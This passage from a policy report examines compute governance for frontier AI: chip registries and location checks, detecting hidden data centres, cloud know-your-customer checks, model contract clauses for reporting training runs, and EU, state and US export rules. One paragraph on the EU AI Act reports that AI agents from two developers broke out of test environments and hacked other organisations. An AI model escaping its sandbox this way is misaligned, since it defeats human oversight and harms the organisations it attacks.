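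The biggest technical weakness is the secret key. Anyone who extracts it from a chip can make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 already has such a key, but it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it. They estimate that secure new chips would take at least two years to develop. A tamper-proof case with its own small processor could be fitted to existing chips after one or two years of development and another year of production. These estimates assume an attacker with the resources of a major state. A registry meant mainly to deter commercial smugglers could probably start sooner, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap.

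US law may soon make location verification compulsory for advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would do this, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund responds to Nvidia's objections to "kill switches" by pointing out that the bill does not require any mechanism that could disable a chip. A location check could show that a registry entry was wrong, but it would not enforce anything by itself.

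A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that location data is of little use without a great deal of other information. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but a registry would also record the owner and, ideally, the customer.

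### Finding what nobody registered

Reconciliation can reveal that chips are missing, but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size below which each method of detecting a hidden data centre stops working.

Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for the building. This threshold relies on one test, in which software that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

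Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws about the same power day and night, unlike most office blocks, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses.

On the usual assumptions, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Even the smallest sites that satellites reliably find could therefore complete training runs large enough to fall under some existing laws. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if dangerous models come to need less compute, detecting hidden capacity will fail before other parts of a control system, such as tracking new chips and monitoring known sites.

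The study treats the 10-megawatt figure with caution, since it rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but an owner who deliberately hides a data centre might conceal one with 10,000 chips or even, with difficulty, 100,000. The study also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which could be the bigger constraint on a private registry with no right to see electricity bills.

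Evidence from the internet is weaker still. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at internet addresses in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that the addresses were not conclusive, because the owner could have routed traffic through China from elsewhere. A registry could use such a finding as a reason to ask questions but not as proof of a breach.

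### Who should be able to read the registry?

Competitors could use a complete registry to work out a developer's plans from its training compute and new chips. Thieves, spies and saboteurs could use it to find the most important clusters. The model registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues would even describe how developers protect their models.

Lava's discovery shows how such data can leak. Lava found the chips through a common Nvidia monitoring tool that some operators had left open to the internet without a password. It could see more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide, belonging to nearly 300 organisations. For the chips in China, the exposed data included each one's exact model and unique identifier. A smuggler could use a list like that to copy genuine identifiers.

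McKernon and colleagues recommend that a registry collect only the information it needs and be "pragmatically confidential and secure". They also want governments to run it directly, with minimal outsourcing. That would rule out a private operator, but a government registry can also leak.

Other designs reduce the detail in the data. Under Belfield's plan, governments would share only limited, aggregated information about data centres with each other. Ping-based checks can reveal a chip's general area without giving its address. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses its Fleet Intelligence software.

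Each of these protections makes some check harder. Aggregated totals hide duplicate identifiers, and an auditor can't compare an anonymous usage report with a developer's declared FLOP. In a private registry, an independent operator could keep the full records and tell suppliers only whether a customer's entries were in order. Nvidia could then refuse to sell to a customer that hadn't reported, without learning what its other customers were building. The operator would itself need outside auditors, because suppliers couldn't tell whether it had checked the entries properly.

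## What could a cloud contract make customers report?

A registry of chips and their owners does not show who rents the chips or how much they use them. The cloud provider knows both, because it bills the customer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed making providers intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks are in the fight against money laundering. A provider would have four roles:

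- securer, protecting its customers' models and data from theft
- record keeper, storing information on who its customers are and how much compute they use
- verifier, checking customers' identities and whether their reports match what the machines did
- enforcer, limiting or cutting off customers that break the rules

Providers already do much of this for business reasons. Heim and colleagues rated record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible with existing tools. They thought ordinary security would probably stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers.

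They mainly had legal duties in mind, but they also pointed out that a provider can write safety conditions into its own terms of service and enforce them itself, as a private regime would require.

### What a provider sees without reading the data

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it reveals | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | A ceiling on the customer's compute | Hardly at all |
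| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines share a job, and roughly what kind of job | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | A closer estimate of FLOP | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Which model the customer is training, and on what | Already hidden |

The billing record is the most useful of these, because it is so hard to falsify. An H100 running at its full rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 28 million H100-hours. A customer that owns no chips and has rented fewer hours than that, from all its providers together, cannot have done such a run. (Training on 8-bit numbers would halve the figure.)

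Heim and colleagues say that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That chip count seems too high. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 38,000 would be enough. A provider that watched only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some runs of 10²⁶ operations.

Chip-hours do not distinguish training from inference, but other signs might. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. In one experiment, software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each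 mistake means reporting an innocent customer. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, checking the declarations against the data, and investigating further where useful, especially when the software is unsure.

### Know-your-customer checks

Egan and Heim's earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that the US government require cloud providers to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers would keep the records themselves and report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as those with unclear funding or an unusually large request for compute.

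Banks have done such checks for decades, with mixed results. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file many more reports, but it also led more customers to evade the rules. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. Compliance with financial crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to be far cheaper because it would cover only a handful of customers.

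Microsoft had called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on AI customers before the Commerce Department proposed a rule for foreign users of American clouds in January 2024. Since then, much of the pressure on data centres has come from export controls. A law firm's 2026 advisory on Mondaq suggests that operators who only host other companies' chips, and who may once have assumed that these controls did not concern them, find out which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. Even an operator outside the United States may be liable for what a tenant or sub-tenant does, and civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

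These checks cover some of the same facts as Egan and Heim's scheme, but for a narrower purpose. A provider that checks customers only for links to China learns nothing about an American developer's next training run.

### Seven clauses

A cloud contract could require that information directly. The following clauses are illustrative, including the deadlines.

1. **Identity and ownership.** The customer gives its registered name and number, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It reports changes within 14 days.
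2. **Notice.** The customer notifies the registry 30 days before any training run that it expects to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute from every provider and from its own data centres. If an unplanned run passes half that amount, the customer gives notice within three days.
3. **Usage reports.** Each month, the provider reports chip-hours by type of chip and site. The customer reports how it divided them between training, experiments and inference.
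4. **Audit.** Up to twice a year, an independent auditor may compare the customer's job records with the provider's data.
5. **Flow-down.** A customer that passes capacity on to others must impose all seven clauses on them.
6. **Suspension.** If the registry confirms that a report is overdue, the provider stops supplying additional capacity after 10 days and suspends the customer's training jobs after 30.
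7. **Disclosure.** Each party allows the other to give the registry this information, despite any duty of confidentiality.

The published terms of two large providers already contain parts of this. They are only a starting point, because a frontier developer normally negotiates its own contract, which stays secret.

The standard customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, requires a valid email address and means of payment to open an account. Customers also declare that they and their owners are not on sanctions lists. AWS's separate service terms (2026) require registration information to be accurate and complete. None of these terms require customers to list their owners. The 25% test in the model clause comes from an American rule on company ownership that Egan and Heim cite.

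Neither the AWS customer agreement nor the terms that apply to all its services require notice of a large training run. But AWS bans another heavy use of computers, cryptocurrency mining, and Google requires approval for it, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a page from a service that tracks changes in companies' contracts. A clause requiring notice of training runs would therefore extend an existing kind of contract term to a new use.

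The main practical difficulty with a compute threshold for reporting is that developers don't always know in advance how much compute a run will take. Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They also think surprises will be rare, because a customer that wants thousands of chips has to ask for them ahead of time and usually negotiates with the sales team.

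The customer and the cloud provider both report usage so that the registry can compare their reports. Customers may worry that Amazon or Google, which develop their own models, would learn too much. AWS already promises not to use data about an identifiable customer's usage to compete with that customer, and a registry would need to make a similar promise.

An AWS customer must also provide information that AWS reasonably requests to check compliance with the agreement. If the agreement included a duty to report training runs, this term would already let AWS ask for evidence. The model clause has an independent auditor check instead, since a developer might not want to show its job records to a rival. Heim and colleagues hope that secure areas built into chips will eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial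 use when they wrote.

The flow-down clause is for resellers. Without it, a provider might know only that an intermediary had rented 50,000 chips. AWS's standard agreement forbids resale, makes customers responsible for their own users, and requires them to suspend users for violations. Google Cloud's terms (2025) deal separately with people who buy through an unaffiliated reseller, and those buyers' contracts would need the same reporting clauses.

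Providers already have ample power to suspend customers. AWS can do so immediately for a material breach, a term it kept in the 14 August 2026 version of its agreement, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Google Cloud added a suspension clause on the safety and abuse of generative AI in October 2024. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google widened its grounds for suspension and allowed itself to charge a full month's fees for "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and attempts to evade usage limits.

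AWS promises not to disclose customers' content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. That exception would cover a report to a regulator but not one to a private registry. Chip-hours are probably not "content", but a negotiated contract may well protect them too. The standard agreement also forbids customers from communicating publicly about their use of AWS, so a developer that published its AWS chip-hours could be in breach.

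AWS could quickly add all seven clauses to its standard agreement, because it can change the agreement at any time by posting a new version. AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026) states that customers accept the changes by continuing to use the service. Domain registries similarly promise to follow ICANN's future policies, but AWS's customers, unlike the registries, have no part in writing the rules. A developer with a negotiated long-term contract could presumably refuse the new clauses until renewal.

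### One run, four providers

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and divides it equally among four providers:

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run is three times the threshold of 10²⁶, but each provider hosts only 75% of the threshold. If the providers used Egan and Heim's warning levels, each would get the 50% warning but not the 80% one. If seven providers split the run equally, each would host about 43% of the threshold and get neither warning.

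Each of these customers would look large. At 40% utilisation, 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 52 million H100-hours, or 24,000 chips for 90 days. A cautious provider might calculate that the same chips could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at their full rate, and ask the developer about it. The developer could truthfully answer that it had used only 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with that provider. Only someone with all four records could see that the total was above the threshold.

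The developer could run the parts at the same time, which requires the four sites to exchange data during training. Or it could train with one provider, save the partly trained model and continue with the next. In that case, each provider would briefly supply about 96,000 chips, so Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of computing as well as the total.

They think splitting is hard at large scale. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. That is reassuring when the threshold is new, but much less so once several companies can each supply 24,000 chips. OpenAI already rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a developer may divide its work without intending to avoid a rule.

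Pooled records, by contrast, make some innocent customers look suspicious. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training it. A combined total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore include a final run of only 7.5 × 10²⁵, with the rest spent on experiments. The total is a reason to use the audit clause. The auditor could then look for a saved model moving between providers, since clouds meter the data that enters and leaves.

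The records also have to identify each customer consistently. The identity clause requires customers to name their owners because a developer could rent through four subsidiaries with different names. Sending the records to an independent registry would avoid some of the antitrust risk of competitors exchanging them directly. Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

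### Developers that own their data centres

Clauses that applied only to cloud customers would miss Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which together use about half of the five leading developers' compute.

Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies should keep the same records on their internal compute use as on outside customers' use, and Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use "internal". An ordinary contract between provider and customer can't achieve this. Meta's AI laboratory is part of Meta, and a company cannot make a contract with itself. DeepMind could sign one with Google, but Google controls both sides and would be very unlikely to sue.

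The developer would have to owe the duty to an outsider. A developer could sign the seven clauses directly with the registry, or a chip supplier could include them in its sales contracts. Nvidia could do this with Meta and SpaceXAI, but it has less influence over Google, which mostly uses its own chips.

Even then, nobody independent would confirm the numbers. Microsoft can check the chip-hours OpenAI reports against its own billing records, but Google would supply both sets of figures for DeepMind. Heim and colleagues think such cases may need direct inspections or a whistleblower scheme, and Egan and Heim suggest a financial reward for employees who report violations. An inspection clause could work in a private contract if the developer agreed to it. Legislation would mostly be needed to protect employees who report false entries from dismissal or lawsuits.

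The same weakness affects some rented compute. Heim and colleagues warn that Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, and Amazon's to Anthropic, give each pair a shared interest in fast progress, and so a reason to collude on false reports. Amazon's confirmation of Anthropic's figures is still useful, because a false report would require people at both companies to keep quiet, but it is weaker evidence than confirmation from a provider with no stake in its customer.

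### Who could sue over a missing report?

Suppose a developer conceals a training run and the resulting model helps criminals attack a hospital. The harmed patients generally could not sue the developer for failing to file a report, because they did not sign the cloud contract. They may be able to sue under tort law, but they would have to prove that the developer was responsible for the attack.

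The law makes an exception for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders whom the parties meant to let enforce the contract. AWS's agreement rules them out almost entirely. A reporting contract could name the registry as a beneficiary of the seven clauses, so the registry could demand a missing report even if the provider did nothing. Giving the same right to the whole public would be more protective, but few companies would sign a contract that anyone could enforce.

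A provider that sued a customer for failing to file a report might recover little even if it won, because damages normally compensate the suing party for its loss, and a missing report causes the provider almost none. AWS's agreement also excludes indirect losses and caps each side's liability at what the customer paid for the services in question over the previous 12 months. For a frontier developer that could be billions of dollars, so the cap matters less than the difficulty of proving any loss.

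The contract could set a sum for each late report, but American courts generally refuse to enforce such a sum if it is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A discount for customers that file on time would probably be safer. The contract could also let the registry seek an order requiring the customer to file the report or admit the auditor. An order would be more useful than money, because the registry's purpose is to get the information.

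### Cutting off the largest customer

AWS can end its standard agreement with any customer, for any reason, on 30 days' notice. But it has little incentive to do that to a customer the size of Anthropic over a late report, because it would lose a great deal of revenue to competitors. AWS would not waive its rights under the agreement by failing to act, but a customer that had missed several reports without consequences would reasonably expect to get away with missing another.

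Under the suspension clause, the registry decides whether a report is overdue. The provider would also need to owe someone other than the customer, such as the registry or the provider's chip supplier, a duty to carry out the suspension. If all large providers had the same duty, the customer could not simply switch to another one, but such an agreement risks being treated as a boycott under antitrust law.

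Suspending a whole account would also harm the developer's users, including businesses that depend on its models. Refusing to provide additional capacity is a milder sanction that would still hinder a growing developer. Heim and colleagues list others, such as reducing the customer's compute or stopping a single job. To stop only training jobs, the provider must be able to tell them apart from inference, which is another reason to require the customer to declare training jobs.

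### Contracts in several countries

An AWS customer's location determines which Amazon company it contracts with and where its disputes are heard. Customers of the American company arbitrate under the rules of the American Arbitration Association. Customers of the Indian company go before three arbitrators in New Delhi, and customers in Brazil go before arbitrators in São Paulo. The American terms forbid combining a case with anyone else's. In India, Brazil and several other countries, the parties must keep even the existence of the case secret.

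These terms are unsuitable for a registry. If a developer rented through subsidiaries in three countries and hid part of the same training run in each, AWS might have to bring three cases, and the arbitrators could disagree about whether the developer had broken the reporting clause. The registry might never learn of the cases. A reporting contract should send all disputes over the seven clauses to one tribunal, let the tribunal combine related cases, and require that the registry get a copy of the decision.

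Arbitration does have an advantage across borders, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. No equally broad treaty exists for court judgments. But a court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy, and it might do so if the award required a local company to send sensitive information abroad.

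Privacy law sets another limit. Egan and Heim's list of identity details includes the birth dates, home addresses and identification numbers of a company's owners and senior staff. European data protection law mostly doesn't cover information about companies, but it does cover information about these people, and the developer cannot waive their rights. The provider could avoid much of the problem by checking the personal details itself and sending the registry only the company's name, registration number and the names of the companies that own it.

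## What do laws already require developers to report about compute?

The European Union requires developers to tell a regulator when a model crosses a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois use a compute threshold to decide which developers their laws cover, but require those developers to report other information. A broader federal reporting order was briefly in effect until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

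### The European Union's two-week deadline

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that these models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total meets this standard. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

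Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second condition matters more, because a developer could finish training within two weeks of crossing the threshold. At 40% utilisation, a developer using all of Colossus 2 could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, 70 times the threshold. According to the Act's introductory recitals, developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

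The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an estimate of its training compute. According to the recitals, the estimate covers pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training), the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning. The developer can argue in the same filing that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new evidence.

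The public learns much less. *Article 52 procedure* reproduces the provision requiring the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list does not have to include compute figures.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They allow it to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose the Act's fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

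The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the number of companies contacted at more than 30.

In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. Their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information. Any proceedings would probably reveal little about how the Commission enforces the compute notification, because the reported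 concern is risk assessment during internal research.

### California, New York and Illinois

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue.

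The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include seven items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it does not have to state the compute used. A developer could therefore make identical entries for a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and one trained with fifty times as much.

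Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million would face no penalty under this law for failing to publish a required transparency report.

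New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely follows California's law, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours and send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

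New York also adds a register of developers. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must give:

- its name and every name it trades under
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
- anyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years
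- three contacts, the first of whom answers official questions

If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer only has to list owners of 50% or more, which for a subsidiary will often be just the parent. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

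This resembles ICANN's accreditation of registrars, but the sanction is much weaker. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of any fees it owes. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

New York's list of required items does not include training compute either. However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate section lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The state could therefore probably require a compute figure by regulation, without new legislation.

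Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI. Registration starts on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, copies New York's list of items but requires yearly renewal. Developers send statements to the state's emergency management agency and incident reports to both the agency and the attorney general. Annual audits begin in 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary to check whether the developer has followed its safety framework and published the required documents. That might include compute records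 if the auditor suspected that the developer had left out a model, but the audit report does not have to give a compute figure.

New York and Illinois both define a "person", and therefore a "developer", as an individual or non-governmental organisation, so a government that trained its own frontier model would not have to register.

### The federal duties that Trump revoked

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required reports on both models and hardware. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³.

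Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 is almost 15 times that threshold. The government could have checked the cluster reports against the reports on training runs.

The order also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule for this in January 2024 that included identity checks on foreign customers. In September 2024, it proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to report quarterly on their current activities and their plans for the next six months.

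Neither rule was final when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the main basis for the September proposal. The January proposal also relied on a 2021 order about foreign use of American cloud services, which stayed in place.

Participation in the process set up by Trump's order on frontier models, signed on 2 June 2026, is voluntary. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, developers may submit a model for testing and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones qualify. Compute plays no part in the process as the summary describes it.

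The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new AI models. The Mondaq summary applies this disclaimer only to the section on frontier models, while The National Law Review applies it to the whole order. On either reading, the disclaimer would not rule out a duty to report compute, because reporting a figure is different from asking permission to train, but the order does not create such a duty. The Mondaq summary also warns that developers may find it hard to stay out of the voluntary scheme, because doing so could harm their reputations and invite national security scrutiny.

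The proposed Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are, but not on what developers train on them. Export controls, including a November 2026 rule on data centres serving certain foreign companies, also impose duties tied to hardware and its users.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | What they report | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
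| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Developer | European Commission | Proof of crossing the threshold, in practice a compute estimate | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Developer | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, model details, risks, incidents; no compute figure | $1 million per violation |
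| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Developer | Public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California, plus offices, owners and contacts; no compute figure listed | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same as California | Developer | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general | Similar to New York, plus audits from 2028; no compute figure listed | Same as New York |
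| US order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second | Developers and cluster owners | Commerce Department | Training plans, security and tests; location and power of clusters | None set in the order |
| US order of June 2026 | Results of classified hacking tests | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies | Early access to the model | None |

### Is training compute a good trigger?

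Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds were short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵ after about 27 months. A developer could then match a model covered by all four laws without crossing any of their compute thresholds.

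Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap. The state laws count the compute used for a model and for later changes to it. But a small model trained from scratch is not a changed version of the larger one, so the larger model's training compute probably does not count toward the small model's total.

A model can also do better on hard problems if it uses more compute on each answer. None of the four laws counts this compute towards the threshold. They do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the common complaint that thresholds ignore everything after pre-training does not apply to them.

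The California and New York laws may have a loophole when two companies share the work, though. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it, and another adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The finished model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but both states define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so arguably neither company qualifies.

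In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute thresholds as a first filter. A threshold identifies models that deserve a closer look, and regulators then use other evidence to decide how dangerous they are. Compute is useful for this because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold also exempts nearly every small company and university from the paperwork.

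The EU Act works much like this, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models that fall outside it. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

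The filter argument is a convincing reason to start with compute, but a less convincing reason to leave the threshold unchanged for years. The argument also doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which the Commission can designate only if somebody notices them.

The main alternative to regulating by compute is regulating by company size. New York moved partly in this direction when it amended the RAISE Act to define a large developer by revenue instead of compute, though a company still has to train a frontier model to qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued for regulating the company rather than each model, with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

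A company's size is easy to measure and doesn't become an outdated measure as algorithms improve, but revenue is a poor guide to what a start-up can train. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost around $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company with no revenue could pay for several such runs with $1 billion from investors, yet it would not have to join New York's register. A test based on research spending would cover such a company, but the regulator would need access to a private company's accounts.

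These objections apply less to a compute registry than to a safety law. A registry records how much compute a developer used, and that figure can be accurate whether or not the model is dangerous. But if compute became a much worse guide to capability, companies and regulators would have less reason to pay for the records.

### What the laws leave to contracts

All four laws rely on developers to count their own compute. Cloud providers that rent out the chips have none of the reporting duties in the table that are in force or due to start in 2027. If a developer wrongly calculates that its largest model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, it stays off New York's list, and the state has no filing to check. Pooling chip-hour data from the developer's cloud providers could reveal the error and provide the outside verification that California's Department of Technology has to consider.

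Contracts could also collect information that the state laws leave out, such as advance notice of a training run, and could cover developers that do no business in Europe or the three states. New York's required list of owners is already more demanding than the 25% test in the model cloud clauses, at least for privately held companies, so a developer could reuse its state filing for the registry.

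Using a private registry entry to meet state reporting duties would be harder. California and New York let developers meet their incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard if the state approves it, but neither state allows this for a private standard. But New York's office chooses the form of the disclosure statement, so it could perhaps accept a copy of a registry entry.

California forbids frontier developers from signing contracts that stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, so the confidentiality terms in a registry's reporting contract would need an exception for such reports. However, California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore override part of the law for a single developer through the terms of a contract to buy its services.

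## How do export rules reach foreign data centres through contracts?

The EU and state laws on frontier models do not require cloud providers to report their customers' compute. US export law, however, gives many of them the task of finding out whether a Chinese company is using their chips, even if it rents them through an intermediary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, set this task in an interim final rule published on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments.

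Many of the companies that must do this work are outside the United States and have no agreement with its government. The rule reaches them largely through their contracts with suppliers of American chips.

### What the rule controls

Since 2023, US rules have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Renting these chips abroad still appeared to be legal. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

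BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing capacity to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

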